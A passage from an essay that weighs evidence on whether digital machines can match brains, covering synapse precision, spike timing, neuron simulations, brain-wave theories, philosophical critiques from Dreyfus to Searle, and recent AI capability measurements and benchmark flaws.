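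The team used electron microscope images to reconstruct every synapse in a block of rat hippocampus, a region important for memory. The block measured 6 by 6 by 5 micrometers and contained 287 complete spines. Images from two other rats brought the number of usable pairs to 17. The sizes of the spine heads varied by a factor of 60, but within a typical pair the standard deviation was only 8.3 percent of the pair's average size. Pairs of small synapses matched as closely as pairs of large ones.

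To turn this into a number of strengths, Bartol and colleagues counted two sizes as different if an ideal observer could tell which of them a given synapse had 69 percent of the time. With a spread of 8.3 percent, each size then has to be about 17 percent larger than the one before. The number of sizes that fit into a factor of 60 is

log(60)/log(1.17) ≈ 26,

and the base-2 logarithm of 26 is about 4.7 bits. With a stricter criterion of 76 percent, there are 23 sizes, or 4.5 bits. A typical analog computer resolves about 10 to 13 bits.

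Twenty-six is a minimum, because errors in measuring the spines could make the pairs look less alike than they are. But greater precision would add little information. If the true spread were ten times smaller, the same formula would give about 245 sizes, which would take 8 bits to record instead of 5. A human brain has very roughly 100 trillion synapses. At 5 bits each, their strengths would fill about 60 terabytes, or a few large hard drives, not counting which neurons connect to which.

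The brain also can't read a synapse's strength all at once. A spike that reaches a synapse often releases no transmitter. If it does so with probability p, then the number of spikes needed to bring the random variation down to a fraction v of the average is

n = (1 − p)/(p × v²).

Bartol and colleagues calculated that, for v = 0.083, this takes 145 spikes if p is 0.5 and 1,306 if p is 0.1. At one spike a second, 1,306 spikes take almost 22 minutes. The researchers suggest that synapses average their activity over minutes when they adjust their size. A person recognizes a face in less than a second. In that time a neuron can also average out the noise by combining signals from thousands of synapses, but then no single synapse's exact strength matters much.

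Later studies found no finer gradations. In *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory*, Samavat, Bartol and colleagues (2024) reanalyzed the block of hippocampus by sorting its spines into non-overlapping bins. They found 24 sizes, give or take about 5. If all 24 were equally common, that would be 4.6 bits, but some were more common than others, which lowers the figure to 4.1 bits.

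A synapse's size could store as little as one bit of information. In *Binary and analog variation of synapses between cortical pyramidal neurons*, Dorkenwald, Turner and colleagues (2022) mapped 1,960 synapses among 334 neurons of one type in a mouse's visual cortex. The sizes fit a model in which each synapse is either small or large, plus some graded variation. The typical large synapse had about 4.5 times the volume of the typical small one. Exactly two synapses linked 160 of the neuron pairs. If one was large, the other tended to be large too, but the graded variation in one was unrelated to that in the other. So experience may set only whether a synapse is small or large, and the remaining variation may be random.

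These synapses were often far apart on different branches, whereas the rat pairs were within a few micrometers of each other, which might explain the disagreement. The evidence for two groups was also barely statistically significant, and the groups disappeared when the team included other types of cell. But neither result suggests that synapses store dozens of bits, and they may not need to. Barrett and van Rossum (2008), in *Optimal Learning Rules for Discrete Synapses*, calculated that for realistic numbers of synapses per neuron, synapses with a few fixed strengths can store about as much as continuous ones.

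### The timing of spikes

Neurons could also carry finely graded information in the exact times of their spikes. Mainen and Sejnowski (1995), in *Reliability of Spike Timing in Neocortical Neurons*, tested how exact these times are in slices of rat cortex. They injected the same current into a single neuron up to 25 times through an electrode.

When the current was constant for 0.9 seconds, the first spike came at nearly the same moment in each trial, with a standard deviation of 0.6 milliseconds. Small errors then accumulated, and the time of the last spike varied by 31 milliseconds. When the current fluctuated as real input does, the neuron fired at almost the same moments in every trial, from beginning to end. In the best recordings, spike times varied by less than a millisecond. Sharp rises in the current apparently triggered the spikes and kept errors from building up.

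This is impressive precision for a living cell, and it supports the view that the timing of spikes matters as well as their number. The amount of information is still modest. Suppose a neuron fires 20 times a second, so that each millisecond contains a spike with probability p = 0.02. According to Shannon's formula, a millisecond then carries at most

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) ≈ 0.14 bits,

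or about 141 bits a second. If the next neuron could read the times to a tenth of a millisecond, the maximum would rise only to about 208 bits a second. A digital recording with one bit for every tenth of a millisecond would capture all of it.

Mainen and Sejnowski blocked the neuron's synapses with drugs to study how it generates spikes, so they left out the noisiest part of the process. *A consensus layer V pyramidal neuron can sustain interpulse-interval coding* describes synapses as the main source of noise in such cells and the random switching of ion channels as the second.

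### Noise in a simulated piece of cortex

Nobody can record every input to a patch of living cortex, so it is hard to tell how much of its variability is noise. Nolte, Reimann and colleagues (2019), in *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos*, studied a digital model instead. The model simulates 31,346 neurons and about 36 million synapses in the part of a rat's cortex that processes touch. The noise in its synapses and ion channels matches laboratory measurements.

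The team saved the complete state of the simulation and restarted from it twice, changing only the random numbers that produced the noise. Within 20 milliseconds, the neurons' voltages in the two runs differed more than half as much as in two unrelated runs. Noise in the synapses alone had almost the same effect as all the noise together.

Then they fixed the random numbers, so that both runs had identical noise, and added a single spike to one neuron in one run. The runs again drifted apart, though more slowly. Even a tiny pulse of current that moved most spikes by less than 0.05 milliseconds eventually made the runs diverge. The simulated cortex is therefore chaotic, and a digital copy that rounded its numbers slightly would soon follow a different path.

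But noise in the cortex's synapses makes two runs of the model diverge faster than a small rounding error would, which supports the view that thought doesn't depend on an exact path of neural activity. This evidence depends partly on the model, though the unreliability of real synapses is well documented. Between some large cortical neurons, a spike releases transmitter at a given synapse only about half the time in laboratory slices, and perhaps a tenth of the time in a living animal.

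The model also showed that such a noisy network can respond reliably to input. Nolte and colleagues gave it spikes recorded from a live rat's thalamus, which relays signals from the whiskers to the cortex. Even in the layer of neurons that depends on these inputs most, they made up only 7 percent of the connections. Still, some neurons fired at the same moments in trial after trial, to within milliseconds, and most of them needed the rest of the network to do so. The input and the connections between neurons determined when these neurons fired, while the fine detail of the starting state made little difference.

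### Digital copies of neurons

A real neuron does much more than the single yes-or-no unit McCulloch and Pitts described. In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020) measured how much more by training artificial networks to copy a detailed model of a large neuron from a rat's cortex, with its full tree of dendrites and many kinds of ion channel. They fed random spikes into the model's synapses, recorded its voltage and output, and trained the networks to predict both for each millisecond.

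A network with one hidden unit was enough for a textbook neuron that just adds up its inputs and fires at a threshold. The detailed neuron needed a network of seven layers with 128 channels each, which accounted for 94.6 percent of the variation in the neuron's voltage. Given one millisecond with a spike and one without, this network rated the one with the spike as more likely to contain a spike 99.1 percent of the time. A network with that score could still predict many false spikes, because real spikes are rare. A neuron that fires twice a second is silent for 998 of every 1,000 milliseconds, so a false alarm in one of every 500 silent milliseconds would roughly double the number of spikes.

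Most of the complexity came from one type of molecule, the NMDA receptor. It lets in current only when transmitter is present and the nearby voltage is already raised, so neighboring synapses affect each other. When the team removed these receptors from the model, a network with a single hidden layer could copy it. Seven layers may also be more than necessary. *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree* notes that the original network has 9.2 million adjustable numbers, but that four layers did nearly as well. The journal version of the study, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), gives a range of five to eight layers and reports that the network also worked well on inputs very unlike its training inputs.

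Critics are therefore right that a neuron is more complex than a logic gate, but millions of digital operations together can be just as complex. The network ran several orders of magnitude faster than the detailed model, so it produced nearly the same results with much less computation.

The main weakness of this evidence is that the detailed neuron was itself a digital simulation. If it left out something important about living cells, the network left it out too. The simulated neuron's synapses also had fixed strengths, so the network copied how a neuron responds but not how it learns.

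*Deep neural networks explain spiking activity in auditory cortex* compares artificial networks with recordings from the brains of living squirrel monkeys. The networks had learned to recognize speech and had never been trained to imitate neurons. Researchers used the activity inside them to predict how many spikes the monkeys' neurons would fire in windows as short as 20 milliseconds. At some recording sites, the predictions captured essentially everything that could be explained, meaning the part of the response that recurs when the animal hears the same sound again, but they did worse at other sites.

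Whole-brain simulations have so far been possible only for small animals. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues published a model of the adult fruit fly's brain, based on a wiring diagram with more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. Every neuron in the model followed the same simple rule, adding up its inputs and firing when the total reached a threshold. When the researchers activated the sugar-sensing neurons, the model correctly predicted which other neurons respond to taste and which ones a real fly needs in order to start feeding. It also identified neurons that make a fly groom its antennae.

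The fly model left out the shapes of the neurons, the hormone-like chemicals that change a fly's state, and learning. It still worked, which suggests that the feeding and grooming reflexes depend mostly on which neurons connect to which, and not on finely graded properties of each cell. But these reflexes are much simpler than general intelligence, and the missing chemistry probably matters more for behavior that depends on mood, hunger or experience.

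### Waves that add and subtract

The most developed recent case for analog computing in the brain concerns brain waves, the rhythmic rise and fall in the activity of large groups of neurons. Earl Miller, Scott Brincat and Jefferson Roy of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published their theory in *The Journal of Neuroscience* in August 2026. Orenstein (2026) explains in *Cognition and consciousness arise from analog computations, says new theory* that the theory starts from the fact that many neurons belong to several networks at once. Some mechanism has to select the right network within a fraction of a second, and changing synapses takes too long.

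Miller, Brincat and Roy propose that slower brain waves, called alpha and beta, control where and when faster gamma waves can process information from the senses. The slower waves reflect goals and memories, and they travel across the cortex like stencils. Where waves meet, they add and subtract, which the three researchers describe as analog computation. The researchers also think that the waves' electric fields act on neurons without going through synapses.

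When two waves meet in the cortex, the brain gets their sum without any separate machinery for adding. Suppose both waves have a frequency of 20 cycles a second, one with a height of 3 units and the other with a height of 2. If they rise and fall together, the combined wave has a height of 5. If one is half a cycle (25 milliseconds) behind, they partly cancel and leave a height of 1. If it is a quarter of a cycle behind, the height is √(3² + 2²), or about 3.6.

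A digital computer can get these results too. It could record each wave 1,000 times a second, round each value to the nearest hundredth of a unit, and add the two lists. The sampling theorem requires only about 40 recordings a second. The result would never be off by more than a hundredth of a unit. For a million points across the cortex, this takes a billion additions a second, and an ordinary graphics chip can do trillions. Such chips also do thousands of calculations at once, although Orenstein contrasts waves, which do many calculations in parallel, with digital circuits that work one step at a time.

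Adding waves is not enough for thinking either, because the brain must at some point turn the sum into a decision, which spikes can do. Suppose a neuron fires when the combined wave rises above 4 units. Neither wave alone can make it fire, but both together can if they are in step. The neuron then computes "and", like a unit in McCulloch and Pitts's networks. Shifting one wave by half a cycle stops the neuron from firing.

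Some evidence from animals suggests that waves organize thought in this way. In 2023 Mikael Lundqvist, Miller and colleagues tested a related idea, which they call spatial computing, on recordings from animals doing memory tasks. The location of activity across a patch of cortex reflected the order of the items the animal had to remember, separately from the activity that identified the items. This fits the image of a stencil, but it doesn't show that the brain calculates by adding waves together. Miller told the Picower Institute, where he works, that the next step is to look for signs of analog computation in brain waves. Other neuroscientists are also cautious. A 2026 review by Lyle Muller and colleagues, which Davis covers in *Why do we have traveling brain waves?*, mentions only "potential roles" for the waves in computation in its title.

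Even if the theory is correct, it doesn't imply that digital machines can't do what brains do. Miller, Brincat and Roy say that waves are an efficient way to coordinate neurons and compute, and that evolution would have favored them because they save energy. They also make a claim about consciousness, based partly on evidence that three anesthetics that act on different molecules all disrupt the waves. But they name no task that requires waves and no result that a digital machine couldn't calculate.

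*Computing with electromagnetic fields rather than binary digits* goes further and proposes such fields as a route to artificial general intelligence. The paper acknowledges that the brain's fields are usually too weak to affect whether a neuron fires, but argues that a change of less than a millivolt could tip a neuron already close to its threshold. This is plausible, but in the simulated cortex of Nolte and colleagues, added random disturbances made runs diverge faster than synaptic noise did only when they exceeded about 1 millivolt. A weak field could still matter if it pushed thousands of neurons in the same direction, because the neurons' separate noise would partly average out. The field's effect would then depend on its broad shape rather than very fine detail, which would make it easier to simulate.

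### Biological computationalism

Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru, who developed biological computationalism, make a broader argument than Miller's. They describe brains as a mixture of discrete and continuous processes with no separate software. The measurements support much of this description. Spikes are discrete events that arise from graded voltages, and removing one type of receptor greatly simplifies what a neuron computes, so molecular processes affect how the whole cell behaves.

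These findings don't rule out simulating a brain on a digital computer. The simulated rat cortex already combines continuously changing voltages with discrete spikes and packets of transmitter. But the close links between levels make it harder to know what a model can leave out. A model of the neuron that left out NMDA receptors would be much less accurate, and there may be other such details that nobody has recognized yet. That is a good reason to doubt claims that someone will soon copy a human brain, though digital general intelligence doesn't require a copy.

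Milinkovic and Aru are mainly interested in consciousness. They think it may depend on a physical system actually having this kind of organization, in which case a simulation could reproduce everything a brain does and still not be conscious.

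## Skill, meaning and experience

Some critics of digital machines base their arguments on human activities such as riding a bicycle, looking at a picture or understanding a sentence. None of these critics names a function that a digital computer can't compute. Hubert Dreyfus and Peter Denning write about skill and doubt that machines could match human performance, so their arguments bear directly on general intelligence. John Searle, supporters of integrated information theory and the neuroscientist Anil Seth make claims about understanding or consciousness, which a generally intelligent machine might lack.

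### Rules and expertise

In 1972, when most AI researchers were trying to write down rules for intelligent behavior, Dreyfus attacked the project in *What Computers Can't Do*. One of his examples is a formula for riding a bicycle by steering along a series of curves whose curvature is inversely proportional to the square of the speed. Cyclists don't consciously apply this formula, and Dreyfus saw no reason to think they apply it unconsciously. It describes what they achieve without explaining how they do it.

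*Intelligence without representation* (Dreyfus, 2002) describes five stages by which adults learn a skill. A novice driver follows rules, such as shifting to second gear at ten miles an hour. An advanced beginner also listens for a racing engine, a sound learned from examples because words don't capture it. A competent driver chooses a plan to decide which of many details matter. A proficient driver sees at once that the car is going too fast for a wet curve but still has to decide whether to brake, while an expert slows down without having to decide. Chess experts can choose good moves in five to ten seconds, too fast for much analysis, and by one estimate a master can tell apart roughly 50,000 types of position.

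This fits many people's experience of learning to drive. But people have little access to their own brain processes, so an expert who isn't aware of any rules might still be using some. In *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do*, Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1992) call that idea exceedingly implausible but concede that it is "not provably mistaken."

Dreyfus's 1972 book also contains an argument about context. In "The box was in the pen," a reader takes "pen" to mean a playpen, because boxes don't fit inside writing pens. In a spy film, though, it might mean a writing pen. A program therefore has to recognize the situation, which requires knowing which facts are relevant, such as what people are wearing but not how many insects are in the room. But what is relevant depends on a broader situation, which the program must also recognize, and so on without end.

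People get around this regress somehow. Dreyfus suggested that babies start with built-in responses to things like smiles, and he said that giving a computer such reflexes and letting it learn "might be a way out." He objected that nobody in AI was trying this, and that the idea didn't explain how fixed responses grow into flexible ones. The first objection is out of date, and the second applies to children as much as to computers.

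### Skill without stated rules

In the 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt built machines that learned from corrections. Suppose a single artificial neuron has to decide when a driver should shift up. It receives the engine noise and the steepness of the road, each on a scale from 0 to 5, and calculates

a × noise + b × steepness + c.

The neuron calculates a × noise + b × steepness + c and shifts up if the result is positive. The numbers a, b and c all start at 0. When the neuron wrongly stays in gear, the program adds the noise to a, the steepness to b and 1 to c. When it wrongly shifts up, the program subtracts them. The trainer alternates between two examples: noise 3 and steepness 1, where the driver should shift up, and noise 2 and steepness 4, where the driver shouldn't. After five corrections, a, b and c are 5, −5 and 1, and the neuron gets both examples right. It can also handle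 new cases, such as noise 4 and steepness 2, where the result is 11 and it shifts up.

The programmer wrote a rule for correcting errors but no rule for changing gear. In an example this small, anyone can read the final numbers as a rule to shift unless the steepness exceeds the noise. A network with billions of such numbers may have no readable rule, even though the chip that runs it follows exact rules of arithmetic.

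Dreyfus welcomed neural networks. In *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (1988), Dreyfus and Dreyfus wrote that the networks might show that "we behave intelligently in the world without having a theory of that world." In 2002 Dreyfus presented them as a model of how experience shapes skill, because training changes a network's connections and the network can then respond without looking up any particular memory. The networks were simulated on ordinary computers, so his own model of skill could run on digital hardware.

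He still doubted that networks would generalize as people do. In their 1992 paper, the brothers retell what they call a legend about an army network that learned to spot tanks hidden behind trees. It passed its first tests, then failed completely on new photographs. All the earlier pictures with tanks had been taken on a sunny day and all those without tanks on a cloudy one, so the network had learned to detect shadows. The brothers concluded that a network would need a human brain's size, architecture and starting connections, as well as a human upbringing, to share our sense of which things are alike. In 1988 they had also required human needs, emotions and a humanlike body.

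Networks do sometimes learn the wrong feature, so the worry about generalization is reasonable. But more varied photographs would have exposed the mistake about the tanks. Nothing on the brothers' list requires a non-digital machine, since a robot with a digital controller can have a body and learn among people.

### Lawful behavior that isn't computation

Dreyfus also argued that a brain might obey physical laws without following a program, just as the planets orbit the sun without solving the differential equations that describe their motion. He accepted that a digital machine with enough memory and time could simulate any physical device, including a brain that worked by analog chemistry. But the machine would be processing information about the chemistry, while the brain was processing information about something like a friend's face.

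That difference limits what a simulation can explain about thinking, but not what it can do. A program that calculated every relevant signal in a speaker's brain would also calculate the signals to the vocal cords, so it would produce the same kinds of sentences.

Dreyfus also suspected that physics might rule out such a program. He cited a calculation by Hans Bremermann that no system can process more than 2 × 10^47 bits a second for each gram of its mass. This limit is a serious obstacle for methods that take exponentially many steps, but not for many others. For example, following 10^26 molecules through 10^15 time steps a second, with 10,000 bits of processing for each molecule at each step, would take 10^45 bits a second, which is below the limit for one gram. No existing computer comes close to that speed, but simulating a brain probably doesn't require following every molecule.

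### Denning's representation problem

In *Turing's Mistake*, Denning (2027) applies the argument from skill to modern AI. He builds on tacit knowledge, which the scientist and philosopher Michael Polanyi summed up in 1966 by saying that we know more than we can tell. The publisher's announcement, *True human-level AI may be forever out of reach*, lists five kinds of tacit knowledge that Denning thinks machine learning cannot capture: common sense, everyday dealings with other people and our surroundings, feelings and perceptions, skilled performance, and social and historical culture.

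Denning's main argument is the representation problem. Computers can use only data and instructions that exist in a physical code. People can't put their tacit knowledge into words or other symbols, so he concludes that they can't give it to machines. As evidence he cites Cyc, a project to write down common sense by hand. After 40 years it had 25 million entries, which weren't enough for programs to match experts.

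Cyc is good evidence against writing common sense down by hand. But a machine can acquire knowledge without anyone stating it, as the artificial neuron did when it learned to change gear. Denning himself expects neural networks to form a "machine tacit knowledge" that people can't understand. If he is right, digital code can hold knowledge that nobody can put into words, and he needs another reason to think that machines can't acquire the human kind.

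Denning's reason is that people and machines can't read each other's tacit knowledge. But a violin teacher can't read a student's brain either, and the student still learns by listening, imitating and accepting corrections. He adds that a robot without a biological body couldn't grasp how a violinist feels while playing. That may be true, but it is a claim about experience, and the robot might still play well.

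Researchers disagree about how much tacit knowledge people could eventually put into words. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) reports that language models can find patterns in experts' decisions and turn them into steps that novices can use. *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) argues that some skills cannot be written down even in principle, because their variables continuously affect one another. A violinist's bow pressure, for example, depends on the bow's speed and position, which also depend on the pressure. But computers routinely solve equations in which every variable affects the others, so this kind of coupling does not prevent a digital machine from learning the skill.

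According to Lowney's *The Rise of the Machine* (2026), the sociologist Harry Collins thinks that inquiry could in principle make explicit both what apprentices pick up from their teachers and bodily knowledge, but not knowledge that belongs to a community. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) describes a recent example from Collins and Thorne, in which scientists decide which papers to take seriously partly through conversations in small, closed groups that language models can't currently reach. The models do lack this knowledge, but so does a student who hasn't yet joined such a group.

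Denning also blames Turing for the belief that intelligence can exist without a body. Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, reply that an intelligent system needs feedback that ties its symbols to something outside them, which a program could get by acting on the internet. They concede that having a body may be the only practical way to learn physical intuition. Even if Denning is right that intelligence needs a body, this counts against software without a body, not against a robot with a digital controller.

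### Do pictures hold more than digits can?

The American philosopher Nelson Goodman gave a precise meaning to the idea that pictures are richer than words. In *Languages of Art* (1968), he called a symbol system dense if there is always a third symbol between any two. A thermometer without markings is dense if every height of the mercury counts as a different reading, but an alphabet isn't, because there is no letter between A and B. Goodman thought pictures were dense too, and that more of their features matter. The same wavy line could be a heartbeat trace, where only its position matters, or a Hokusai drawing of a mountain, where its thickness and shade matter as well.

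Digital codes aren't dense, because each has only finitely many symbols of any given length. But people can't make use of unlimited detail. Ma and Narayanan point out that beyond a certain resolution, the eye's light-sensitive cells can't distinguish a digital image from a continuous scene, and that listeners can't hear the difference between recordings above a certain sampling rate.

The amount of data in human vision is large but manageable. People can make out stripes as fine as about 60 light-dark pairs per degree of the visual field, so by the sampling theorem an image needs about 120 samples per degree. A view of 100 degrees by 100 degrees needs 144 million points, which take up about 540 megabytes at 30 bits of color each.

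Goodman anticipated part of this reply when he discussed forged paintings. He argued that a difference nobody can see today may still matter, because people can learn to see it. Practice sharpens perception, but it can't add cells to the eye, so engineers can choose a resolution finer than any amount of practice could reveal. If people use microscopes, the image has to match what the microscope can resolve. A sufficiently fine digital image therefore preserves every difference a person could use, even though it isn't dense in Goodman's sense.

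The philosopher Fred Dretske (1981) drew another contrast between pictures and sentences in *Sensation and Perception*. The sentence "The cup has coffee in it" conveys nothing more specific than that, so it carries the information in what he calls digital form. A photograph of the cup also shows its shape and roughly how much coffee there is, so it carries the same information in analog form. Similarly, a picture can't show that two things differ in size without showing which is bigger.

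In this unusual sense, a signal can be analog without being continuous. In one of Dretske's examples, a speedometer with 100 possible readings feeds a device that uses four tones to tell a novice driver which gear to use. If all speeds are equally likely, a reading of 43 miles an hour carries about 6.6 bits of information, while the third tone, which sounds from 25 to 49, carries 2 bits. The speedometer has finitely many states, but it counts as analog because it gives more detail than the tone needs. A digital photograph is analog in the same way, and a list of its pixel values is the enormously long sentence that states everything it shows.

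Dretske's theory gives critics of digital machines little help for another reason. He thought the senses deliver information in analog form, and that thinking begins when the mind discards some of it. A child with sharp eyes may take in more detail from a daffodil than a nearsighted teacher, but only the teacher knows it is a daffodil. To recognize one, the child must learn to ignore the differences between daffodils. On this account, the essence of thought is converting the rich detail of perception to digital form.

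### Symbols and understanding

In 1980, Searle used a thought experiment to argue that running a program is never enough for understanding. He imagined sitting in a room with a rulebook for answering written questions in Chinese, a language he didn't know. By matching the symbols by shape, he could give answers as good as a native speaker's. He would be running the program without understanding any Chinese. *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* states the general principle that syntax, the rules for handling symbols, is not enough for semantics, their meaning.

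Critics often reply that Searle is only one part of the system, and that the whole room might understand Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorize the rulebook and still understand nothing. Our intuitions about this case are hard to trust, because nobody could do what he describes. If a program needed a trillion operations for each word, a person doing one a second would take about 32,000 years to produce one word. This doesn't show that the room understands, but it weakens the argument that it obviously doesn't.

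Searle's story assumes that the room's answers are as good as a native speaker's, so it gives no reason to doubt that a digital machine could have general intelligence.

He later added that nothing is a computer by its physics alone, because an observer has to interpret its states as symbols. He claimed that some pattern of moving molecules in the wall behind him matched a word-processing program. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) gives a simpler example, a circuit that outputs 5 volts if both its inputs are 5 volts and otherwise outputs 0. The circuit computes "and" if 5 volts means "true," but "or" if 0 volts means "true."

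So the label depends on the user, but the circuit's response to each pair of voltages doesn't. A motor connected to the circuit would turn on in the same cases whatever labels people used. Searle's wall has no comparable ability, since pressing a key wouldn't make its molecules respond as a word processor would. A machine's performance depends on physical responses like the circuit's, whatever gives symbols their meaning.

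### Simulated storms and simulated sums

Searle also argued that simulating something doesn't reproduce it. A simulated hurricane doesn't make anything wet, so a simulated brain might not have a mind. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, respond with the example of a simulated calculator. If it gets 4 from 2 + 2, it has really added the numbers. Simulation keeps the pattern of a process and discards the material, so it reproduces things that depend only on the pattern. Chandaria and colleagues conclude that the hurricane argument assumes an answer to whether consciousness depends only on the pattern.

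Simulating general intelligence is more like simulating addition, which gives real sums, than simulating a hurricane, which produces no real wind. If a simulated mathematician finds a valid proof, the proof is real, and a simulated translator's work can be as useful as a person's.

Integrated information theory explicitly separates behavior from experience. It holds that consciousness depends on how strongly a system's parts affect one another as a whole, measured by a quantity called Φ (phi). Campero and colleagues reproduce an example of three circuits, each with three binary units, that all produce an output after counting eight signals. The circuits behave identically, but because they are wired differently, two are integrated wholes and the third splits into separate parts, so its Φ as a whole is zero.

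A system without feedback also has a Φ of zero. Suppose a network with feedback runs for 100 steps. An engineer could build 100 copies in a row, each passing its state to the next, and get the same outputs without any feedback. If the theory is right, the original could be conscious while the row of copies was not, and no test of their outputs would reveal the difference.

Some supporters conclude that ordinary digital computers can't be conscious whatever program they run, because their signals all pass through components, such as a central processor, that keep Φ low. But binary units can have a high Φ if they have the right connections, as the example shows. According to the theory, the problem is therefore how ordinary computers are wired, rather than their use of 0s and 1s.

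Seth, a coauthor of Chandaria's report, holds a view called biological naturalism, and in 2025 he argued that consciousness probably depends on life, including the processes by which an organism maintains itself. If he is right, a digital simulation of a brain would leave out something essential, as a simulated hurricane leaves out water. Every being that we confidently regard as conscious is alive, but this is weak evidence that consciousness requires life, because until recently every being that could hold a conversation was alive too.

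Campero and colleagues discuss a similar claim about analog processing. A good digital approximation might be enough for consciousness if the brain's analog processes matter only for what they achieve. But if being analog is itself necessary, no digital machine could be conscious, however well it performed. Biological computationalism raises the same possibility.

Chandaria and colleagues agree that intelligence and consciousness are separable in principle, but find that many features theories associate with consciousness are also useful for general intelligence. More capable machines may therefore become stronger candidates for consciousness, at least on some theories. The researchers' illustrative estimates of the probability that current language models are conscious range from below 1 percent to roughly 80 percent, depending on which theories someone favors and how they read the evidence.

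## What digital AI systems have done

A digital machine that performs a task refutes the claim that no digital machine could. AlphaGo did this for top-level Go when it beat Lee Sedol in 2016. Such successes are much weaker evidence that digital machines can match every human ability. People have more abilities than anyone could list, so a machine could pass every test so far and still lack one of them. A failure doesn't prove much either, because a later machine built from the same kind of chips may succeed.

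### Long tasks and judgment

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, rates the difficulty of a task by how long a skilled person takes to do it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 percent time horizon as the length of task on which it should succeed half the time. METR hires professionals in software, machine learning and security to do most of the tasks, runs each model six times on every task, and fits a curve to the results. The curve has the form

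p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b),

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If b is 1, for example, a model with a horizon of 27 hours succeeds 80 percent of the time only on tasks of up to 6.75 hours.

Public models have now reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The longest horizon in March 2025 was about an hour. Kinniment and colleagues estimate that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, which is a tenfold increase each year.

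The human times behind these figures are rough, so the growth rate of the time horizons is better established than their length. Faisal (2026) notes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the human times for the new, longer tasks are mostly estimates. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, a pseudonymous analyst, ErnestScribbler (2026), reworked METR's data to allow for errors in the human times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent, but a systematic error could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

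METR's tasks are also more clearly defined than most work. They come with complete instructions, and a program can score the result. Employees draw on past conversations, familiarity with a project, and the tacit knowledge that Denning emphasizes. METR therefore compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire could do in two hours.

The figures are lower for real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) studies the company's AI agents, which are models that act on a computer over many steps. It estimates that in October, working without help, they completed 46 percent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 percent. The success rate depended heavily on the kind of work. It was 79 percent for tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35 percent for launching one, and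 25 percent for writing the software that serves models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that the agents still have trouble with research judgment, planning experiments and the quality of their software, and that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a long time to fix.

The writer and investor Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks greatly overstate what models can do. Naam calculates that, at 80 percent reliability, models handle tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's chart are 33 and 41 times longer. Part of this gap comes from how METR's tasks were timed, because a specialist might do them up to ten times faster than the people who set the times. A tenfold difference would still leave a factor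 of three or four, which probably reflects how messy real work is. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reached a similar conclusion after giving six models tasks from the daily work of the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

The models are weakest on tasks where a program can't check the answer. METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the results useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Part of the reason is that companies train them with reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards successful attempts. This works well for code and mathematics but badly for choosing a research direction, where success is hard to define and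 may take years to confirm.

That is a weakness in the training, and it would remain if the same training ran on analog hardware. It also seems to be shrinking. Faisal reports that a year earlier METR had rated every model "clearly below the bar" at designing tests, while Anthropic's Opus 5.5 now reaches "borderline above the bar." But there are so few tasks of this kind that it is hard to predict how fast models will improve. All of these tests take place on a computer, so we can learn almost nothing from them about physical skills such as playing the violin.

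### Leaked answers and gamed scores

Landgrebe and Smith think benchmark scores are poor evidence of ability. Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from real software projects. Models had to fix each fault so that the project's own tests passed, and the best scored close to 80 percent. OpenAI stopped reporting results on the benchmark in February 2026, after its staff audited 138 problems that a strong model kept failing and found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of them, including tests that rejected correct solutions. Models from several companies could also reproduce some official solutions from memory, which strongly suggests that those solutions were in their training data.

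Memorized solutions raise a model's score, while tests that reject correct answers lower it. The audit found about 82 flawed problems, or 16 percent of the whole set. If all of these flaws made correct solutions fail, an honest, perfectly skilled programmer would score only about 84 percent. A score near 80 percent on this test therefore tells us little about how good a model is, but we can't assume that the true figure is lower.

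Companies can also game a ranking without cheating on any single question. Landgrebe and Smith cite a study of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous answers, which found that some companies privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best result. If a company tests 20 equally good versions, and chance typically moves each score by 10 points, the highest score will be about 19 points too high on average. Landgrebe and Smith relate such problems to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

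They also point to the many errors in software that language models write, and to outages at Amazon in March 2026. But they add in a footnote that language models are very effective in software engineering if people carefully review the output.

The objection is a good reason to distrust individual scores, especially on old public tests, but it is much weaker against success on problems nobody had solved. No training data contained a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and the tasks that OpenAI researchers give their agents come from unfinished work.

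### Predicting events

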